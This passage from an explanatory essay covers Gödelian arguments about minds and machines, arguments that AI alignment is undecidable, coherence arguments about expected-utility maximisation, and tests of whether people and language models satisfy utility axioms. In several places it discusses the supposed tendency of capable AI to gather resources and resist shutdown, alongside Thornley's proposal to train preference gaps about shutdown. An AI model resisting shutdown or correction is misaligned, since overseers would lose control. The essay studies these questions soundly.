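The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a related difficulty in 1967. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system in detail, and a system that matched a human mind might be too complex for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help him write the sentence, which is mechanical once they have the axioms and rules, but they would still have to find out whether the system was consistent. The Goldbach example shows how hard that can be, even for a short list of axioms.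 Benacerraf's objection therefore leaves open that people are machines that cannot verify their own program.

C. H. Whiteley suggested that people, too, are unable to consistently assert some truths. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although anyone else can see that it is true. The comparison is imperfect because a Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers and Whiteley's is not. But it shows that if one thinker can assert a sentence and another cannot, that is only weak evidence that they are different kinds of thing.

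### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid having to inspect the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument in a form that follows the philosopher David Chalmers:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths.
3. On this supposition, F is sound, and so is F′, which consists of F plus the statement that I am F.
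4. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
6. But on the supposition that I am F, F′ can prove whatever I can work out, including this sentence.
7. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my mathematical reasoning.

The contradiction shows that I cannot both be a formal system and know that my reasoning is sound. Penrose denies that I am a formal system, but one can just as well deny that I know my reasoning is sound. Chalmers thinks the argument is most vulnerable here, and he argues that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that one is a formal system.

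Mathematicians' mistakes also give reason to doubt that claim. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody noticed the proof's error until 1890. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable, and that his argument requires soundness only of what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true. McDermott found this term too vague. It could cover whatever mathematicians feel certain of, which could have included Kempe's proof for eleven years, or only statements that really are true, which mathematicians cannot always identify.

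Penrose also inferred that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain. Chalmers says that readers who reject the Gödelian argument have little reason left to accept this claim.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or some Diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations, are absolutely unsolvable.

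If a machine could list everything that people could ever prove about numbers, and the list contained no errors, Gödel's method would produce a true statement missing from it. People could never prove that statement, so it would be absolutely unsolvable for them. If no machine could produce such a list, human mathematics would exceed what any machine can do.

Lucas thinks that Gödel rejected the second alternative, which would leave only the superiority of the mind. But nothing in the theorem rules out problems that people can never solve. The disjunction also idealises people, since "everything that people could ever prove" assumes mathematicians who make no mistakes and have unlimited time. D. Boyer pointed out in 1983 that any real person proves a finite number of theorems, which a machine could store. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could still do, so his argument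 concerns an idealised mind as well as an idealised machine.

### Machines that change their minds

The objections so far do not challenge the premise that a machine's statements are the theorems of a formal system. Wang rejects it in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*. An axiomatic system in his sense has fixed axioms, rules that never lead from truth to falsehood, and guaranteed consistency. Many AI systems instead take in new information, draw plausible conclusions that later evidence may overturn, and may hold contradictory beliefs. Wang calls these open systems and argues that Gödel's theorem does not apply directly to their reasoning.

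Lucas had considered a machine like this in 1961. Rogers had suggested a program that adds unproved claims such as Goldbach's conjecture to its axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that if the program follows definite rules, one can construct a Gödel sentence for it. He later added that a computer's low-level operations completely determine its high-level behaviour. Wang replies that two levels can have different properties even when one determines the other. For instance, a computer works with decimal numbers although its hardware stores only bits.

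A simple program can come to accept permanently the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. It starts by accepting every claim of the form "all numbers have property P", where a calculation can check P for any single number. It then searches forever for counterexamples and drops a claim whenever it finds one. Every false claim of this form has a counterexample, which the program eventually reaches, so in the long run it keeps exactly the true ones. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, and so does a Gödel sentence, which amounts to the claim that no number encodes a certain proof. If a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, so the program never drops it.

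Gödel's theorem allows this because no mechanical procedure can list the claims that the program will keep. A mechanical procedure can always list the theorems of an effectively axiomatised system, and Lucas notes in a footnote that his reply to Rogers needs such a list. However, the program has no mathematical insight, and it can never determine which of its current beliefs it will keep.

A program that has some false beliefs about numbers is still computable, so a formal system can describe its entire run, with theorems such as "at step 900 the program accepts Goldbach's conjecture". This system has a Gödel sentence, but its theorems describe what the program does and are different statements from the program's beliefs about numbers.

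Wang's objection therefore defeats Lucas's 1961 argument, which assumes that whatever a machine produces as true is a theorem of a consistent system. It does not defeat an argument about claims that a program permanently marks as certain. We can list those claims by running the program, and if they are consistent and include enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem shows that some truth is missing from the list. We can restate Penrose's argument about unassailable truths this way, so the reason to reject it is still its assumption about soundness.

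Wang also writes that a learning system can solve problems that are not computable, by which he means that it can find satisfactory answers to some cases without a fixed procedure for all of them. He accepts that this is consistent with Turing's results, which concern procedures that must get every case right.

### Is alignment undecidable?

The best known of those results is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop when given that input. Suppose a program, H, could do this. We could then write another program, D, that reads a program's code, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

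This limit does not separate people from machines in any obvious way. By Turing's analysis, a clerk following rules cannot solve the halting problem either, and no one knows of another method people could use for every case. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false, so deciding whether even this one program stops requires solving a famous problem.

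Rice's theorem, which Majumdar applied to certifying AGI, extends the undecidability of halting to any property of what a program computes, such as harmfulness, that some programs have and others lack. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI would harm people. Given any harmless program M, one can write a new program that runs M and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when M stops, so a general test for harm would solve the halting problem.

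Rice's theorem rules out a test that gives the right answer for all programs, but it does not prevent us from establishing whether a particular AI system is aligned. We can still prove things about particular programs, such as one that answers "no" to every question. A test may also give correct answers about many programs and report "don't know" about the rest. A cautious operator could then run only the programs that pass.

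*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes a similar point about arbitrary programs. A person with paper and pencil could in principle carry out any program, but we hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. The programs they actually carry out serve some purpose. This makes the theorem less relevant to the systems people will build, although a program with a purpose can still be very hard to analyse.

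Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" for sufficiently general AI, and propose letting AI agents with different inclinations keep each other in check. But a property can hold even if no general test for it exists. For example, some programs never stop, although the halting problem is undecidable. The paper also reports experiments measuring how far language models shifted one another's opinions in debates on ten ethical topics, but these do not bear on the mathematical claim.

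### Systems designed for verification

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no test for alignment works on every AI system and recommend designing systems that we can verify. They assume a judge function J(i, o), which returns True if output o is acceptable for input i. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is True for every input i.

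They suggest starting from components that provably meet this condition and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Alternatively, if M always stops, the designer can run J on each output and substitute a harmless answer whenever J returns False. The combined system then satisfies J whatever M does, but it is somewhat slower and less useful than M alone.

An ordinary neural network can in principle be tested exhaustively, because it performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed length, and there are only 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. But checking every input of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks a second.

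Halting alone does not make alignment decidable, despite the paper's title. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some harmless program M for n steps, and does something harmful if M has stopped by then. It stops on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if M never stops. A general test for harm, even one limited to programs that always stop, would therefore solve the halting problem. A designer needs a fixed limit on the number of steps or on the length of the input to leave only finitely many cases to check. Melo and colleagues recommend a step counter for AI agents, which call a model repeatedly in a loop and might otherwise run for ever. They also acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the main difficulty in practice is defining J.

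Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a system that can rewrite itself would need a guarantee covering every finite form it might take. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which implies that no program can decide, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. This theorem, too, concerns arbitrary sentences, and computer scientists can still prove particular claims about systems of every finite size, such as that a sorting method works on lists of any length.

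He then considers rules that a system uses to update itself. For a class of these rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, he proves that no program can determine in general whether an update will keep a program safe. He infers that we can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

That inference fails even for rules of this kind. Let "safe" mean "prints a prime number". Suppose the update rule replaces a program that prints a number with one that prints the next prime, except that a program that prints 2 becomes one that prints 4. The rule makes one safe program unsafe, so his theorem applies. But if the first program prints 3, its successors print 5, 7, 11 and so on. The behaviour changes at every update, and it is easy to prove that every version is safe.

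A designer could also allow an update only if it comes with a checked proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita says such measures sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. How much a system would lose depends on what its users need it to do, which is outside the scope of Rice's theorem.

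## Must a capable machine maximise expected utility?

Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit what machines can do. A different group of results has led many AI safety researchers to expect that a capable machine will make its choices in one particular way. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, has three steps:

1. If no set of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's choices, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
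2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Many of the researchers who think a capable machine must maximise expected utility also infer that it would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off, but those inferences need further assumptions.

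The argument seems to go back to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave a well-known exposition in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He describes a "large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility. He says his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

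Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that if humans cannot catch a powerful AI making circular choices, it will still look coherent to them. This changes his claim from one about the machine to one about what people could notice.

### Money pumps

Yudkowsky's first example is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she starts with a mushroom slice and would pay a penny each time to swap her slice for one she prefers.

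| Swap | Slice she now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1 penny |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2 pennies |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3 pennies |

A hundred rounds would cost her $3. In Arbital's version only the first swap costs anything, but losing one penny makes her strategy dominated, because she could have kept both her slice and her money. The loss can also happen without a swindler, as in Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

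A diner who knew that these three offers were coming, and that they would end once she refused one, could avoid paying for all three. She would see that if she bought the onion slice, she would then buy the mushroom slice and end up where she started, but three pennies poorer. She would prefer the pineapple slice to that outcome, so she would pay one penny for it and refuse the onion slice.

A different series of offers makes her pay unnecessarily even if she looks ahead. Suppose the cook first offers an onion slice for a penny. If she declines, he offers a free pineapple slice, and if she declines that too, she can have either mushroom or onion for free. She knows she would choose mushroom at the last stage, because she prefers it to onion. She would therefore take the pineapple at the second stage, because she prefers it to mushroom. Since she prefers onion to pineapple, she pays a penny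 for the onion at the first stage, even though she could have had it for free at the last.

Yudkowsky also describes a money pump against agents that violate the independence axiom. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires 0.5u($1m) < 0.45u($5m), or equivalently u($1m) < 0.9u($5m), so no utility function can satisfy both.

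Someone could exploit such a person with a switch that selects either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at $1 million, and a coin toss will decide whether the selected prize is on offer at all. Before the toss, he is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to switch to the larger prize. If the toss goes his way, he prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to switch back. This works only if he doesn't look ahead, because if he foresaw the second payment, he would leave the switch alone.

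### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also violate the axioms by having what the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it held an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. That person has a preferential gap. The completeness axiom rules out gaps but allows indifference. An agent that has to choose will pick something in either case, so a single choice cannot show whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

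The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. It starts with A+. Someone offers B in exchange, and the agent accepts, since it has no preference against the trade. Someone then offers A in exchange for B, and it accepts again. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

This is a dominated strategy, but the agent's preferences did not force it to make either trade, whereas the diner could have refused a swap only by acting against a preference. Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps could avoid the loss by following a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A+ may keep B but may not take A.

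The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes required the agent to act against its own preferences. Thornley shows that it never does, assuming the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbids Y because the agent earlier turned down something better, X. Anything worse than Y is also worse than X, so the rule forbids that too. The agent therefore never has to take an option it likes less than a forbidden one, as long as some option is still allowed. At least one always is, because an agent that looks ahead would not have turned down X if every later option were worse.

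The rule does make choices depend on history. It allows an agent that has always owned the album to swap it for the egg, but forbids that swap if the agent gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album.

### What the theorems prove

In 2023 Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that none of the theorems researchers usually cite establishes the first step of the coherence argument.

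| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Representation theorems (von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey) | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets that lose for certain | Any restriction on preferences |
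| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 0.6 probability of landing heads and 0.7 of landing tails. They would trade one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they would value that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. The trade loses them 0.2 apples either way. But someone whose probabilities add up to 1 could still have circular preferences about pizza.

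The complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to supporting the argument. With two possible worlds, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each world. Together the points form a region, and the undominated policies lie along its upper right edge. If the region has no dents, a straight line can touch it at each of these points without crossing into it, and the line's slope gives the probabilities that make that policy optimal. But an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have a single utility number for each outcome, so we can't plot its policies this way.

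The requirement that the region has no dents is also an assumption. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount. It can pass, or it can bet $1 on either heads or tails and get $3 back if it is right. Neither bet dominates passing, because each loses a dollar in one of the two cases. But if heads has probability p, the two bets have expected utilities of 3p − 1 and 2 − 3p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and passing, which has an expected utility of 0, never maximises expected utility.

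The theorem deals with this by letting the agent choose a bet at random. Tossing another coin to pick the bet gives an average gain of 50 cents in either world, which dominates passing. This works only if the agent values a random choice at the average of its results, an assumption that is already a large part of expected utility theory.

According to Thornley, Omohundro's derivation fails for the simpler reason that he overlooked completeness, and so treated any preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option.

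### Replies to Thornley

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a counterexample in the comments on Thornley's essay. Let m(i, j) be the amount an agent would pay to swap world i for world j. Suppose that these amounts never add up to more than zero around any closed loop of swaps, so nobody can make money by leading the agent round in a circle. Then if m(1, 2) and m(2, 3) are both positive, m(3, 1) must be negative, since otherwise someone could profit by leading the agent from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Shah's theorem thus derives a kind of consistency from the absence of money pumps.

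Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent puts a price on every swap. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he found that sense odd, since every theorem has assumptions and English summaries usually leave some of them out. They agreed about what the mathematics shows and disagreed mostly about what to call a coherence theorem. Shah also thinks that coherence theorems alone cannot establish a risk from AI.

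Yudkowsky replied by proposing to fill the gap in the complete class theorem with money pumps. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and he didn't expect the agent to object. Thornley answered that an agent following his own rule would object. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of something that is powerful and can steer the future but is neither coherent nor dominated. He said that without one, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything.

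Another commenter suggested an agent that prefers one bundle of fruit to another only if it contains at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, with more of at least one. These preferences have many gaps, but an agent that also follows Thornley's rule won't make dominated trades. The example falls short of what Yudkowsky asked for, since nobody has built a powerful AI this way, but it shows that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still want things.

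The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money pumps for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He concludes that rationality requires the axioms, which is different from predicting that AI systems will satisfy them. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The pump he discusses for completeness has the same form as the trades with the egg and the album, so it doesn't force a loss either.

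The case of transitivity shows why completeness matters so much. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C for free, it might take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. An agent that foresees these trades takes A at the start. But it would also pay a penny to take A at the start, whereas without the later trades it might have picked C, so it is paying to avoid having more options. Thornley calls this behaviour irrational, but the strategy is not dominated, because the agent never settles for something worse than another available option. He has also become less sure that we should assume agents know about trades in advance when predicting what AI systems will do. Without that knowledge, the pump works, and the agent can pay two pennies for A when it could have had A for free.

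### Would an agent close its own gaps?

Even if gaps in an agent's preferences don't force losses, the agent might do better without them. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that it would, using the example of two people who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one.

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
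| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. No utility function can represent this by treating a lack of preference as equal utility, because pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, even though the pair prefers pepperoni.

Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then get one offer to swap, for anchovy if they have mushroom and for pepperoni if they have anchovy. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep what they have, with an average utility of 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John. Their combined ranking is now complete, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy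 above mushroom.

The deal can also be unfair. If David and John start with anchovy three times out of four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gives up his veto only one time in three, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4 and the remaining quarter shifts from mushroom to pepperoni. This raises David's average to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with preference gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit itself to complete preferences.

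They themselves list several problems with the argument. One that weakens it considerably is that John and David ignore the future when they judge each swap but consider it when they sign the contract. When the two starting toppings are equally likely, both of them do better on average by accepting both swaps than by refusing both. If they compared whole plans before learning which topping they had, they would already prefer to accept both swaps, without having to settle how they would choose between anchovy and pepperoni on any other occasion.

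Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalises this answer. Petersen proposes a rule under which an agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, provided that none of its strict preferences is part of a cycle. The result covers three kinds of planner:

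- A naive planner chooses the best plan now and reconsiders at each step. If there is uncertainty, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated planner predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
- A resolute planner sticks to its original plan even if it would later prefer to deviate.

Even a rule that prevents losses might gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the egg and the dollar, for example, the agent treats the album as better than the egg. Petersen compares this to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. He also considers agents that later encounter options they had never thought of. Some gaps in their preferences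 close, but only if new options appear, and he proves a permanent upper limit on how many.

One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent settles its gaps at the start instead of gradually. A commenter on Thornley's essay had suggested that an agent with gaps behaves like one that picks a utility function at random before each game and then plays by it. These objections concern whether the gaps would make a useful difference to what the agent does, and they don't affect the proofs that it avoids losses.

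Thornley proposes training AI systems to have gaps in their preferences between being shut down early and running for longer. A system with complete preferences would have to be exactly indifferent between the two, and any small change to either would give it a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it. A gap can persist despite small changes. The proposal would fail if coherence arguments ruled out gaps in capable agents.

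Petersen's proofs show that capable agents could have gaps, but not that ordinary training would produce such agents. One critic argues that for any capable agent with gaps, we can construct a similarly capable agent without them, which will often be simpler. Thornley accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding how it works, may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He denies that the theorems or money pumps show that they will.

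### Restricting the utility function

Shah pointed out in 2018 that even if the conclusion of the coherence argument is true, we can't predict anything from it alone, because any behaviour, even a brick's, maximises some utility function over whole histories. The diner's circular trades do so if the history with the highest utility is the one in which she has pineapple first, onion second and mushroom third, and pays a penny each time. By that utility function she got exactly what she wanted, so her strategy was not dominated.

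This is awkward for the coherence argument, because we can't derive predictions from step 3 unless we restrict utilities to certain things, such as final outcomes or money. Someone then has to show that AI systems care about those things.

Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator shows how much follows from restricting what an agent cares about. Robert has $100 million to spend and cares only about the total number of lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves 29 fewer lives for the same money. If no swap of this kind would save more lives, there must be some price per life that fits his choices. He will have bought everything that saves lives for less than that price, except items too large for his remaining budget, and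 turned down everything that costs more.

That is a definite prediction about a budget, and it doesn't require Robert to have a price in mind. But it assumes that he wants to save as many lives as possible, and Yudkowsky notes that no theorem proves this. A claim that an AI system will use money or energy efficiently needs a similar assumption. Shah therefore thinks people who worry about AI must argue separately that it will have goals at all, and he finds some of those arguments plausible.

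### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales agrees that the conclusion is uninformative without restrictions on the utility function. He also rejects both steps that lead to it.

Bales challenges the first step by arguing that nobody has a proper money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent cares so much about avoiding some disaster that it would pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of it, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. This violates continuity and may seem foolish, but the agent gets something for its money every time. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote wellbeing that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Such a system might well be willing to pay the penny to escape even a tiny risk of that suffering.

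The case for the second step is that developers, markets and AI systems themselves will all select for competence, and exploitable preferences get in the way of competence. Bales replies that some successful organisations have such preferences. Imagine a company board that decides by majority vote:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
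| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board of three directors that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent. This happens when two directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Many companies use majority votes despite facing strong competition. This at most suggests that circular preferences can survive competition, because a board that rarely votes on the same three options in turn would seldom suffer from them.

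Bales then compares the benefits of perfect consistency with the resources it requires. An exploitable preference does no harm until the agent meets a harmful series of choices. Another party can arrange such a series only if it knows about the preference and can supply the goods. Someone determined to take advantage of an AI could instead use false information or threats, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those. Perfect consistency takes computing power and development effort that could improve the system in other ways.

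An AI that designs its own successor may also have a reason not to remove the cycles in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the designer considers a waste because it prefers C to A.

Bales suspects that these costs outweigh the benefits, but he doesn't measure either. He thinks a weaker claim can still be defended, that competition and training will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. He also disagrees with Thornley about completeness. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, because he wants to predict behaviour, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when preferences are defined this way. Thornley's reply to this definition is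 that preference gaps also show up in behaviour, since an agent with a gap between two options may still choose either one after someone adds a dollar to one of them.

In 2024 Wentworth, who had argued that agents would close the gaps in their preferences, conceded part of Thornley's case. He wrote that the classic theorems derive expected utility from properties that it is not obvious a powerful agent must have. He argued that researchers would need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent before they could prove that such agents maximise expected utility. He suggested starting with agents that steer parts of the world far from them in space or time, and said the theorem still had to be worked out.

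## Do people and language models satisfy the axioms of utility theory?

Many people violate independence, the axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two options doesn't change which one is preferred. The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. Some researchers report that these models satisfy nearly every axiom tested, and others report frequent failures, but the two groups have often used the same names for different measurements.

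### The Allais paradox

Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In Savage's version, a lottery has 100 numbered tickets, and a person chooses first between A and B and then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

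Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and D, which has nearly the same chance of paying out as C and a prize five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. Let u($0) = 0. Preferring A to B requires

u($500,000) > 0.1u($2,500,000) + 0.89u($500,000),

and subtracting 0.89u($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11u($500,000) > 0.1u($2,500,000).

Preferring D to C requires the reverse, 0.1u($2,500,000) > 0.11u($500,000). Ordinary caution about risk cannot explain the pattern, because the two inequalities contradict each other whatever the utilities of the prizes are.

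To see that independence is the axiom at fault, let M be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing. Each option is then a mixture:

- A = 0.11($500,000) + 0.89($500,000)
- B = 0.11M + 0.89($500,000)
- C = 0.11($500,000) + 0.89($0)
- D = 0.11M + 0.89($0)

A and B share an 89% chance of $500,000, and C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, the shared part cannot affect which option someone prefers. Someone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer $500,000 to M, and so must prefer C to D.

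The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people in Israel, where a typical family then lived on about 3,000 pounds a month, to make hypothetical choices.

| Problem | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| With a sure option | 2,400 pounds for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
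| Without a sure option | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

Taking a 66% chance of 2,400 pounds away from both options in the upper problem produces the lower one, so independence requires the same choice in both. Most respondents violated the axiom by making the popular choice in each problem. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people give extra weight to certainty. A 1% chance of getting nothing matters much more to someone who could have had a sure 2,400 pounds than to someone who will probably get nothing anyway.

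### Savage's correction

Savage first chose A and D, but came to regard this as a mistake when he laid out the tickets as in the table above. He noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, and decided that those tickets should not influence him. On the other eleven tickets, each pair offers a choice between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he kept A and replaced D with C.

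Independence implied only that Savage's two choices were inconsistent, so he could equally well have kept D and replaced A with B. Allais thought it reasonable to care about certainty, so he kept both choices and rejected the axiom. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky showed people the arguments for each position, and many continued to violate independence. This counts against the idea that anyone who understands the axiom will accept it, though it does not refute the axiom as a norm. Savage's case for the axiom relied largely on how convincing it seems on reflection.

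### Tests that found near-compliance

Researchers can put thousands of such choices to a language model cheaply. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), drew the most attention to the question. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome from the pooled answers. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences. For the largest, under 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle. For large models, the utility fitted to a lottery was also close to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of the values are undesirable.

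The economist Isaiah Andrews regards that conclusion as contested. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) that found substantial remaining incoherence. He also reviews an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to spend at varying prices. Suppose a shopper has $10 each day:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
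|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $8 |

On each day she could have bought the other day's fruit and had $2 left over, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases. She scores 0.8 on a standard index, because her choices stop contradicting each other only if we treat her as having had 80% of her budget. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four kinds of task, higher than human subjects in comparable experiments. However, the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so there were limited opportunities for contradictions to appear.

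*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of its risk. The model had to name the portfolio it preferred in one token, which is a word or piece of a word. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Buchanan and Foster read these probabilities directly for seven models and estimated them for the other five, mostly from repeated answers.

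| Property | Requirement | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The reply is one of the listed labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves from worse than a fixed one to better, the odds pass through even | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If P beats Q and Q beats R, then P beats R | 0.857 to 1.000 |
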